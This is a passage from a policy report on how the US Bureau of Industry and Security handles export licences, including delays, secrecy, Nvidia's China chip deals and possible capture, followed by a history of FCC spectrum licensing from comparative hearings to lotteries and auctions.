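Very little of the change came from Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives officials broad discretion, and BIS and the other departments set a review policy for each listed company. Most companies face a presumption of denial, but the policies set for Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020, during Trump's first term, allowed officials to consider many applications case by case. From November 2020 to April 2021, which included the end of that term and the start of Biden's, BIS approved 113 licences for Huawei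 and returned 48 applications, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). For SMIC it approved 188 and returned 17.

BIS's explanation changed with its leaders. In 2024 it defended the approvals as following the policies set in 2019 and 2020. In its fiscal 2025 report, it accused the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications. Both descriptions could be partly right, because a policy of case-by-case review allows officials to approve an application but doesn't require them to. BIS added 142 entities to the list in 2025, but this cannot explain the fall in licences, because a longer list should lead to more applications. Most of the change probably came from how officials used the discretion they already had.

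BIS can also loosen its policy without new legislation. In January 2026, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Trump had announced a month earlier that he would allow the sales.

### Do similar applications get similar answers?

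Licensing decisions can change between administrations, and voters may want them to. A more basic test of consistency is whether two similar applications would get the same answer in the same year, but there is little evidence on this.

The inspector general's audit examined 76 of the 17,801 China licences that BIS approved in fiscal 2018 to 2022, and found that none broke the regulations. This is good evidence that officers usually followed the procedure. For a simple random sample of that size, finding no violations would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 4%, or some 700 licences. The auditors also did not sample denied or returned applications, and they compared each file with the rules, not with similar files. Where the rules leave the decision to an officer's judgement, two officers could reach opposite conclusions on similar applications and both pass the audit.

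Even the meaning of a "presumption of denial" is unsettled, because neither the 2018 act nor the regulations define it. The House committee's majority describes an application to export technology to a company on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing, while State worried about giving the company certain information whatever the reason. BIS granted the licence. The majority wants the presumption to mean refusal in essentially every case, which would make decisions more consistent by removing most of the discretion.

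In fiscal 2017 to 2019, the Operating Committee decided 412 difficult licence cases without a consensus among the departments, and the annual number rose from 112 to 179. In 60 of these cases, about 15%, the decision went against most departments. The House committee's majority worries that Commerce can override the others because it both chairs the Operating Committee and sits on it as a member. Its figures do not show whether the chair was too lenient in those 60 cases, since a decision against most departments could also have been a denial.

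Some of the disagreement may have been about access to information rather than the merits. Officials from other departments told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because BIS would then have to share more information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS did not give reviewers ready access to all relevant information. For instance, Energy officials did not always know that BIS had written a report on a foreign buyer's reliability.

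GAO also examined the conditions that reviewers attach to licences, such as limits on sending technology on to China. Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said those conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. Defense officials learned of the removals only when they searched old licences for precedents. If reviewers cannot rely on past licences to show what the departments agreed, they will find it harder to treat similar applications consistently.

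Outsiders cannot settle the matter by matching applications for the same item and a similar buyer, because the law keeps the applications confidential.

### How long exporters wait

The official average rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in calendar 2024 and 62 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of 2024, while Biden was president. Critics of the Trump administration often compare 2023 with 2025, as Senator Elizabeth Warren did in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), but that comparison doesn't show when the increase happened.

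Exporters describe much longer waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports a survey of 31 firms conducted between January and March 2026. Of the respondents, 56% reported an average review time of more than 180 days, and a third reported 300 days or more. Only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. The median wait was 210 days for firms with China as a main market and 135 days for the others, although there were only seven firms in the latter group.

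CSIS acknowledges biases in its sample. It distributed the survey through three industry associations with an interest in faster licensing, and firms with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply. About two-thirds of respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and 94% were large firms. CSIS could not verify their answers.

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, ran its own survey in July 2026, also with 31 respondents, some of which may have answered both surveys. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that 66% had licences pending for at least three months and 31% had licences pending for one to two years, while 56% said comparable licences had taken one to three months before this administration. The sample leaves out firms that export only to allies, and some questions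 had only about 20 answers. The 66% counts firms with any licence delayed that long, so it would include a firm with one delayed application and 50 quick approvals.

The official average and the surveys could both be accurate. BIS calculates its average from the applications it has processed, which leaves out those still waiting. If it decided 80 of 100 applications in 40 days each and left the other 20 pending for a year, its average would still be 40 days. The surveys are good evidence that some exporters face very long delays, particularly for chips and for China, but they cannot show how common such delays are among 30,500 applications.

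Some of the longest waits may be deliberate. Several firms told CSIS that BIS was holding China applications at the final stage until its leaders gave policy guidance. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg article carried by Transport Topics, reports that officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing soon after Trump took office in 2025, and that the pause lasted months. People familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas previous heads had rarely got involved in individual applications. Another person familiar with its operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and attributed the fall in processed licences partly to a 43-day government shutdown and partly to a 15% drop in applications.

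A long wait can have the same effect as a refusal if the customer buys elsewhere. More than half of the firms in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of delays, and BIS would not record those lost sales as denials.

### Staffing and a proposed reform

GAO found that BIS had not matched its licensing staff to its workload. The unit that reviews applications had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, while the number of applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. That works out at about 114 applications per position at the start and 174 at the end, although not everyone in the unit reviews licences. The whole bureau grew by 182 positions, but more than half went to a new office that protects communications technology from foreign threats. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan for the whole bureau since 2016.

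The unit then lost experienced people. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of its 218 employees had left by spring 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers, according to people familiar with the matter. Headcount across BIS had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024. The person who defended the bureau to Bloomberg said many who left were disgruntled and unwilling to change how they did their jobs.

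Staff losses may have made the recent delays worse, but they cannot explain why the average processing time had already reached 60 days in 2024. Workload does not fully explain the delays either, since BIS processed far more applications in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2025 and took less time on average. Harder cases and closer political control are plausible causes, but the published figures cannot separate their effects.

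GAO recommended that Commerce make a long-term staffing plan, give other departments access to all the relevant information, consult them before changing licence conditions and agree written guidance on those conditions. Commerce accepted all four recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still lists all four as open.

In April 2026, Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026. Under the bill, Commerce "should" decide applications within 90 days, which is weaker than the existing regulation. If Commerce had not decided after 120 days, it would have to tell the applicant why. GAO would audit the process and publish its findings.

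The bill would probably do more for transparency than for speed. Every quarter, Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees how many applications it had received, approved, denied and returned. It would also have to report average and median waiting times by country and type of item, and how many applications had been pending for at least 90 days. Congress could then see delays that the current average can hide. The figures would not show whether BIS treated similar applications alike, and the bill does not require Commerce to publish them.

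## Who can see export licensing decisions, and who can sway them?

The public sees almost nothing of individual export licensing decisions. Applicants see their own, congressional committees can ask for any of them, and courts rarely review them. Well-connected firms can learn more than others, and a few can take their case to the president. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, testified in December 2026 that he had negotiated with Donald Trump over the government's share of chip sales to China.

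### What the law keeps secret

The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4820(h)) bars the Commerce Department from releasing licence applications, licences, BIS's decisions or evidence from investigations to the public unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest.

The export law's confidentiality clause blocks most requests for licensing records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. One of that act's exemptions protects records that another statute keeps secret, and the clause cites that exemption. If a journalist asks which companies have licences to supply Huawei, BIS can refuse without showing that an answer would do any harm. The Export Administration Act of 1979 already contained nearly the same clause, which the D.C. Circuit quoted in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003).

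Applicants have more rights, because the licensing section of the U.S. Code requires a procedure for telling them the status of their application and the reason for any denial. But an applicant who finds the reason unconvincing has little recourse. The 2018 act exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually requires agencies to invite public comment before making a rule and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. A firm can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it generally cannot sue on the grounds that a decision was unreasonable or that a competitor got a different answer.

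The National Academies noted that the 1979 act was the only major export control statute with such an exemption from judicial review. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, examined the issue in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991). Congress kept the exemption when it wrote the 2018 act. As a result, exporters have no large body of court rulings from which to learn how BIS should treat similar cases.

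### The case for secrecy

A licence application describes what a firm sells, who is buying it and what the buyer will do with it, all of which would interest competitors. The Commerce Department has argued that even a list of licence holders could reveal competitively significant facts when combined with other information. If applicants expected rivals to read their files, they might tell BIS less, which would make its reviews worse. Secrecy also protects intelligence, because a published refusal could alert a buyer that American agencies were watching it.

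Protecting prices and intelligence is a good reason to withhold some information for some time, but not to hide everything indefinitely. A price matters most to competitors while a deal is under negotiation. A refusal may be based on intelligence, but the foreign buyer knows about an approval once the goods arrive. Neither reason justifies withholding totals by country and type of item.

The law lets a congressional committee publish confidential licensing information if the full committee finds that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced such a release on 19 November 2026, covering AI chips that Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell to China. Mast called it the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. The companies had asked to export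 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved about 880,000, or 26%. This rate is not comparable with BIS's 85% approval rate for applications because it counts chips. The companies may also have asked for more than they expected to get.

The release let outsiders examine particular decisions for the first time. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review. However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added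 some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. It also quotes the stock analyst Stacy Rasgon, who thought approving about one chip in four did not look careless.

It is harder to tell whether the release harmed the companies. Nvidia's shares fell 3.3% that day and AMD's fell 7.7%, while the Nasdaq fell 2.2%, but investors may have been reacting to the political row rather than to any loss of trade secrets. The records cover only the two American companies and one type of product that the committee chose during a scandal, so researchers cannot use them to test for favouritism across BIS's work.

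### Letters to a single company

BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule. Its regulations let it tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a named item or customer, usually because the goods might end up in military use. Exporters call this notice an "is-informed" letter. The company must comply once it receives the letter, but a competitor that has not received one can keep selling a similar product.

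The regulations let BIS impose a licence requirement by letter, without amending them each time. The main advantage is speed, because drafting a rule can take months and buyers who hear about it may stockpile the product. A letter also lets BIS deal with one dangerous customer without burdening a whole industry. But competitors cannot check whether BIS is treating them equally, and outsiders have no chance to comment. The public often learns of a letter only because a listed company has to tell its investors about a large loss, so letters to private companies are easier to miss. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on AI models this way, in a letter to Anthropic.

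Officials can send and withdraw letters quietly. In May 2025, BIS sent letters restricting sales to China by the leading makers of chip-design software. It lifted the restrictions in early July, after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce. The software was presumably just as useful to China's armed forces in July as in May, so the letters seem to have served partly as bargaining tools.

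### The 2025 reporting law

In August 2025, Trump signed the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025). It requires Commerce to report every year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee on applications to supply organisations on the Entity List, or on a separate BIS list of military end users, in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For each application, the report must name the exporter and the buyer, describe the item, estimate its value and give the decision. It must also list the results of checks on how buyers used the goods.

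The public can see only the overall statistics. The act exempts individual cases from disclosure and requires Commerce to leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), a law firm alert, Congress could already request all the information the act gives it. But Commerce must now send it without being asked, so the committees can spot cases they did not know to ask about.

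The reports have large gaps. Commerce must give the date of each application but not the date of the decision, so the committees could not calculate waiting times from the required information. Commerce also does not have to say which departments objected. Being on the Pentagon's list, as Tencent is, would not bring a company's chip purchases into the report.

The first report was due in August 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025). By early December, there seemed to be no public confirmation that it had arrived. The November release does not settle whether it had, because a committee chair can request licensing records at any time. The reporting duty is subject to the availability of appropriations, which gives Commerce a possible excuse for lateness.

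Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer interviewed by Export Compliance Daily, thought the law could deter some applications because companies would fear leaks and congressional inquiries. He also expected BIS to take longer over the applications it has to report. If he is right, the approval rate could change even if BIS's standards stay the same.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with American limits on sales to China. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the chip there, and Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the April measures as restrictions on certain companies' AI chips.

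Huang met Trump at the White House that July. Within days, Nvidia announced the government had assured it of licences for the H20. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from permitted sales to China. Trump told reporters he had first asked Nvidia for 20%. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips", as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

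The payment appears to conflict with the U.S. Code, which forbids any fee in connection with "the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The administration could argue that the companies agreed to the payment voluntarily, or that it was for the sales rather than the application. A court might never decide the question, because Nvidia and AMD had good reason not to sue over a deal that reopened a large market to them.

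In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. This time the government would take 25%. A year later, Huang testified under oath that Trump had first asked for 50%, Huang had countered with 15%, and they had settled on 25%. Cameron reports that Huang described a licensing mechanism that let Nvidia ship the chips in return for payment. In January 2026, the government imposed a 25% tariff on such chips entering the United States on their way to other countries, which gave the charge a separate legal basis.

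BIS switched to case-by-case review for the H200 the same month. Commerce says the new rule also "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarises Teter's testimony on how officials worked out the detailed conditions. Around early 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter proposed security conditions. Teter passed them to Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. He combined their views and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with several government departments.

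The committee said in its headline that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. Its summary shows that they commented on a draft, but does not identify any change that BIS made as a result. Regulators often ask companies whether a proposed condition is practical. In this case, unusually, the companies whose use of the chips would be restricted could comment privately through the seller, while American critics of the sales had no such opportunity.

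Kessler told the committee in July 2026 that there had been "very few" chip shipments to China. One analyst blamed Beijing for not authorising imports. Reuters later reported that several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. By November, Nvidia was reporting quarterly revenue of $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in China, according to Inquisitr, although the company said it had since stopped shipping H200s there. A 25% share of that revenue would be $600 million, and sums this large give a government a financial reason to approve exports, whatever their risks.

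### The November 2026 rule

Export rules already restricted Chinese companies' purchases of advanced chips, but did not stop them from renting the chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, BIS tightened the controls by releasing *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A data centre already serving such companies has 90 days to obtain a licence.

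The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing capacity, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US-headquartered companies are exempt from this second requirement if the sales are properly reported. The exemption may reflect a lower risk of smuggling, but it also gives American data-centre companies an advantage over local ones.

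BIS will review applications under the data-centre requirement case by case, so the rule gives officials more decisions to make and does not ban the business outright. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legality of some earlier data-centre projects. Companies will find those claims hard to challenge in court.

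It is somewhat unclear whether BIS was responsible for the rule. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Specialist agencies do not usually announce that other parts of the government wrote their rules. The wording suggests that the White House had taken over the issue, but it does not explain why.

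The rule's timing points to political pressure. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before it came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) notes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule also came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping. These events fit Peltzman's model, since Nvidia lost ground once a scandal had drawn public attention. Huang returned as chief executive with Trump's help a week after the rule's release, but the rule stayed in force.

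### How much did Nvidia's access matter?

*Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang named Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. His testimony also establishes that he and Trump bargained over the government's share. In this respect the deals fit the definition of political capture.

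We can only infer that Nvidia's lobbying caused the changes in policy. The order of events supports this, because the H20 reversal closely followed a meeting, and the administration allowed the H200 only months after restricting a much weaker chip. But Trump may have had other motives. He was negotiating with China over trade, and some of his officials argued that selling American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on them. According to Huang, Trump also saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States", so he may have cared more about the money than about pleasing Nvidia.

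Investigators may never be able to separate these motives. Huang could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with Trump or Lutnick. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 answers of "I do not recall" and notes that he routinely deletes his messages.

Nvidia's case meets part of the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for regulatory capture. The company pressed for access to the Chinese market, and policy moved towards what it wanted. A critic would still have to show that the sales were against the public interest and that Nvidia's pressure plausibly caused much of the change. The November rule also makes it harder to argue that the company consistently got its way.

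### Lawyers with connections and advisory committees

Most exporters cannot call the president, and some struggle to find out whether anyone is working on their application. In the CSIS survey, several firms said they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to get updates on their applications. The law already entitles applicants to this information, and some firms said BIS used to share it routinely. Only 8% of respondents rated the bureau "very responsive", and 71% called lack of transparency a key problem.

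This is evidence of unequal access to information. It does not show that the lawyers changed any decisions, although a firm that learns of an official's concern early can answer it sooner. CSIS warns that the practice puts smaller firms at a disadvantage, but how much is hard to know because the survey reached few of them.

BIS also hears from industry formally through its Technical Advisory Committees, where company experts advise the bureau on matters such as which technical limits make sense and whether foreign firms already sell a similar product. Critics can reasonably worry that members will argue for weaker controls on their own products. But BIS has few other ways to learn about new technology quickly, and a standing committee with known members is easier to watch than a private call with one company's lawyer.

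CSIS recommends reviving the committees, which suggests that BIS has let them weaken. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) also finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry. When formal channels close, the companies that can still reach officials have less competition for their attention, so industry's overall influence may not have fallen.

### Evidence against capture

BIS has imposed large penalties on American companies. In July 2025, the chip-design company Cadence pleaded guilty to illegal exports, including sales to an alias of a Chinese military university, and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments through South Korea. Miller & Chevalier reports that this was the maximum the law allowed and the second-highest penalty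 in BIS's history. The bureau received an extra $44 million for enforcement and related work in fiscal 2026 and asked for another $215 million for 2027. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising while training and outreach for exporters have slowed.

The long delays in licensing are also evidence that industry does not control the bureau. Exporters have lobbied against the delays and lost sales because of them. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary by Imran Khalid, cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82% of firms with delayed licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, though these firms have an interest in saying so.

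BIS staff have sometimes resisted even Nvidia. Kessler, the head of the bureau, directed Teter to its enforcement officials. When Teter asked them in 2025 about their investigation of Megaspeed, they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing case, and Nvidia apparently did not get the information.

This evidence counts against the idea that industry as a whole has captured BIS. It is weaker evidence against favouritism, because an agency can punish Applied Materials and keep most exporters waiting while giving a few well-connected companies special terms. The president can also overrule an independent-minded staff. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, but suspended the rule within two months because of trade talks with China.

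Tang reports that Senate bills would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Review could expose a bad deal before any chips were shipped, but it would also give companies more politicians to lobby.

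## What happened when spectrum licences were awarded on merit, and did auctions end the discretion?

For almost half a century, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose between rival applicants for radio and television licences on merit. The contests were slow, officials applied the criteria inconsistently, and at least one commissioner took money from a lawyer working for an applicant. Auctions, which began in 1994, removed most of the commission's discretion over who gets a new licence. The FCC still decides whether licence holders may renew, sell or merge, and in 2025 it approved a merger after the buyer made promises about news coverage.

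### How a comparative hearing worked

Congress took the phrase "public interest, convenience, and necessity" from public utility law and used it in the Radio Act of 1927 and the Communications Act of 1934 without defining it in either. Officials regulating railways could at least ask whether a district needed another line, but those licensing broadcasters often had to decide which of several qualified applicants should get a city's only available channel.

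In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court held that when the FCC received rival applications for the same frequency, it had to hear both and compare them before choosing. Fetzer had applied to open a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and Ashbacker, which owned a station in nearby Muskegon, had applied to move to the same frequency. The two stations would have interfered with each other. The FCC granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and scheduled a hearing for Ashbacker's. The court found that this hearing would be meaningless because the frequency had already been assigned.

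This became the comparative hearing. Each applicant made its case to an examiner, who took evidence and recommended a winner. The commissioners could overrule the examiner. The Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum* describes how members of the public could also comment. Applicants had far more protection than exporters have at BIS, because the FCC published its reasons and losing applicants could go to court.

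In 1965 the commission tried to make its decisions more predictable with a policy statement. The statement set two aims, the "best practicable service" to the public and the widest spread of control over the media. An applicant that owned other stations or newspapers was therefore at a disadvantage. The commission would also consider whether the owners would work at the station, what programmes they proposed, how they had run stations before, how efficiently they would use the frequency and whether they had good character. It gave these factors no fixed weights.

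### Why a court rejected the main criterion

In practice, the owners' promise to work at the station often decided the case. The FCC called this the integration of ownership and management, and by the 1980s it was scoring it with a formula. Judge Williams (1993), in *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission*, set out how the scoring worked. For each owner who would help manage the station, the FCC calculated

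score = 10,000 × s × (h/40)²

where s is the owner's share of the business and h is the number of hours a week the owner promised to work. It then added up the owners' scores. A sole owner who promised 40 hours got 10,000 points, and one who promised 30 hours got 5,625. If two applicants were at least 1,250 points apart, the FCC treated the gap as "clear", and nothing else about the owners, such as experience or local roots, could close it.

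Small differences in the promised hours could therefore decide who got a station. A veteran broadcaster who had always lived in the town but offered 36 hours a week would score 8,100 and lose to a newcomer who knew nothing about broadcasting and offered 40. Offering 37 hours would still leave the veteran 1,444 points behind.

Susan Bechtel applied for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware. The other three applicants promised to manage the station themselves and she did not, so her application got little attention, although her signal would have reached 21% more people than the winner's. The FCC argued that owners who work at a station have stronger incentives to run it well, take more interest in it and know more about what the community wants. In 28 years it had collected no evidence for any of this. Winners could drop their promise after a year without penalty, or sell the station to an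 absentee owner, and the FCC didn't know how many had done so.

The formula also failed to measure what it was supposed to. In one case, the FCC gave full credit to an applicant whose managing partner had paid $10 for a 10% stake, because the agency counted voting power and ignored the investors' money. Applicants arranged their businesses, and sometimes their families, to score well. In the Selbyville contest, co-owners who were best friends swore not to consult each other, and wealthy retirees promised to move to small summer towns in Delaware and work there.

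The commission's last defence was that the criterion was at least objective. The court answered that the arithmetic depended on a series of judgement calls. Nobody had data to show why the hours should be squared rather than cubed. The FCC had counted a community affairs director as a manager in one case and refused to count a very similar job in another, without mentioning the earlier decision. The court ruled that the preference was arbitrary and therefore unlawful.

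Williams did not think a better formula would have solved the problem. He wrote that any formula for identifying a good broadcaster would tempt applicants to fake the qualities it required, and that relying on commissioners' intuition would offer "rich opportunities for graft and corruption".

### Influence on the awards

There had already been graft of this kind in Miami. In 1957 the FCC awarded the city's Channel 10 to a subsidiary of National Airlines, although its own examiner had recommended a local radio station owner. The following year a House subcommittee discovered that one commissioner, Richard Mack, had received money from a lawyer working for the airline. Mack resigned. Prosecutors charged him and the lawyer, but the jury in their first trial could not agree, and a later jury acquitted the lawyer. The FCC cancelled the award and gave the channel to the only applicant that it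 found had not approached commissioners improperly.

In a 1959 article, *Comparative Television and the Chancellor's Foot*, the subcommittee's first chief counsel, Bernard Schwartz, also accused the commission of treating a criterion as decisive in one case and giving it little weight in the next. This made favouritism hard to rule out, because the commission could justify almost any winner using half a dozen unweighted factors.

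The evidence about Lyndon Johnson's family is more circumstantial. In 1943, while Johnson was a congressman, his wife bought a struggling radio station in Austin, Texas, for $17,500. The FCC soon let it broadcast for longer hours and move to a better frequency. In 1952 the family company got the only commercial channel assigned to Austin in the VHF band, which most television sets of the time could receive, and the business made the Johnsons rich. The biographer Robert Caro has documented Johnson's close relations with people at the commission. But no rival applied for the television channel, and there is no known record of an official granting a licence as a favour. Would-be competitors may have stayed away because they assumed they would lose, in which case Johnson's influence worked without any action by the FCC.

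### Renewals

Television and radio licences lasted only three years for much of this period, and every station was supposed to justify keeping its channel at each renewal, but the FCC almost always renewed. About 140 stations lost their licences through revocation or non-renewal between 1934 and 1978, according to a study in the *Journal of Broadcasting*. By the late 1970s the commission was renewing thousands of licences a year, which implies a renewal rate well above 99%.

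A rate that high could mean nearly every station was doing a decent job. The contested cases suggest the commission was also reluctant to take a station from its owner. In August 1965 RKO applied for a three-year renewal of its Los Angeles television licence, and a rival challenged it two months later. By the time the case reached Judge Davis on appeal, nearly ten years had passed. The FCC had chosen RKO, and the court upheld the decision. In 1969 the commission did give a Boston newspaper's television channel to a challenger, which alarmed the industry. But the newspaper had never held an ordinary secure licence, because of earlier improper contacts with the commission's chairman.

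If the FCC compared an incumbent with newcomers on equal terms, every owner risked losing an expensive business to whoever made the best promises, and few would invest. But if it favoured incumbents, the comparison was mostly a formality. Congress ended these contests in 1996. The FCC must now renew a broadcast licence if the station has served the public interest and has not broken the rules seriously or persistently, and it may not consider whether someone else would do better.

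### Coase and Hazlett

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that rights to use frequencies should be bought and sold, not awarded through contests. When he explained this to the FCC that year, one commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke. Coase pointed out that land and labour are scarce too, and that people normally get them by paying. Scarcity therefore did not justify licensing, as officials had long claimed it did. Two stations on one frequency interfere with each other, but so would two farmers planting the same field, and both problems can be solved by defining who has the right to use what before trading begins.

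In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), the economist Thomas Hazlett, later a chief economist at the FCC, argued that the government chose licensing because it suited both established broadcasters and politicians. Licensing, on his account, kept out competitors and made broadcasters depend on politicians' goodwill. The usual explanation is that Congress had to act because stations were drowning each other out by 1926, but Hazlett argued that courts were already starting to protect stations that had used a frequency first, and that legislators knew this.

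Hazlett's argument explains why the licences were free. A broadcaster that has received a valuable licence for nothing, and needs it renewed, has a reason to please officials that it would not have if it had paid the full market price. His account of motives in the 1920s is less well supported, because the research on the 1927 broadcast band that Moss and Carpenter describe is evidence against part of it.

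### The cellular lotteries

Mobile telephones made comparative hearings unworkable. The FCC planned two cellular licences for each local market and began by holding hearings for the largest cities. Applicants submitted detailed engineering plans that were often hard to tell apart, and each round brought more applications. The commission then switched to lotteries, which Congress had authorised in 1982. According to Judge Williams in *Corporate Telecom Services Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, one licence in each market went to a telephone company and the other to a different kind of firm, and the commission held a lottery wherever several applicants competed.

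A lottery removes favouritism, but it attracts speculators. Suppose a licence is worth $5 million and an application costs $5,000. Applying is worthwhile as long as the chance of winning is better than one in a thousand, so people will keep applying until there are about 1,000 applicants. Together they will have spent $5 million on applications, the entire value of the licence. In general, the number of applicants rises towards the value of the licence divided by the cost of applying, so making applications cheaper brings in more people.

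The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. Many came from people with no intention of running a network, and new firms prepared near-identical applications for them. In the best-known case, a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. Resale got licences to firms that could use them, but only after a delay, and the public received nothing for the licences.

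### Auctions

Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the first took place in July 1994. For most of them, the FCC adopted a format in which it sells many licences at once over several rounds, until nobody will raise a price. A regional company can therefore switch its bids from one city to another as prices rise, or assemble a group of neighbouring licences.

The FCC checks applicants in two stages, as it explained to Congress (FCC 1999). Before the auction, bidders submit a short form about their ownership and make a payment based on how much spectrum they want to bid for. This deters the frivolous applicants who had flooded the lotteries. Only the winners complete a full application, and other parties can then petition the FCC to deny them the licence. Officials therefore examine one applicant per licence for basic fitness and don't have to rank competing applicants.

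The same letter gave average times to complete each method.

| Method | What decides the winner | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | Officials' view of merit | 720 days |
| Lottery | Chance among qualified applicants | 412 days |
| Auction | Highest bid from a qualified bidder | 233 days |

These averages probably make auctions look a little better than they were. RCR Wireless' *SPECTRUM AUCTIONS WORK, FCC TELLS CONGRESS IN 42-PAGE REPORT* had reported identical figures from an earlier FCC study, so the 1999 letter seems to have repeated them without adding later auctions. The averages cover the time from application to award but not the time it takes to write the rules for a band. The FCC put the normal period from proposing the rules to collecting the money at one and a half to two years. The methods were also used for different services, and the FCC was promoting a programme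 it was proud of. Still, a hearing took about three times as long as an auction. Outside the FCC, the Congressional Budget Office also found auctions rapid, efficient and cheap compared with both alternatives, and GAO later added that they were more transparent.

The auctions raised far more money than almost anyone had predicted, including $8.0 billion between 1994 and 1996. GAO found little or no sign that they had raised prices for customers or slowed the building of networks. One reason is that a winning bid is a sunk cost, so a company will charge whatever price earns it the most, regardless of what it paid for its licence.

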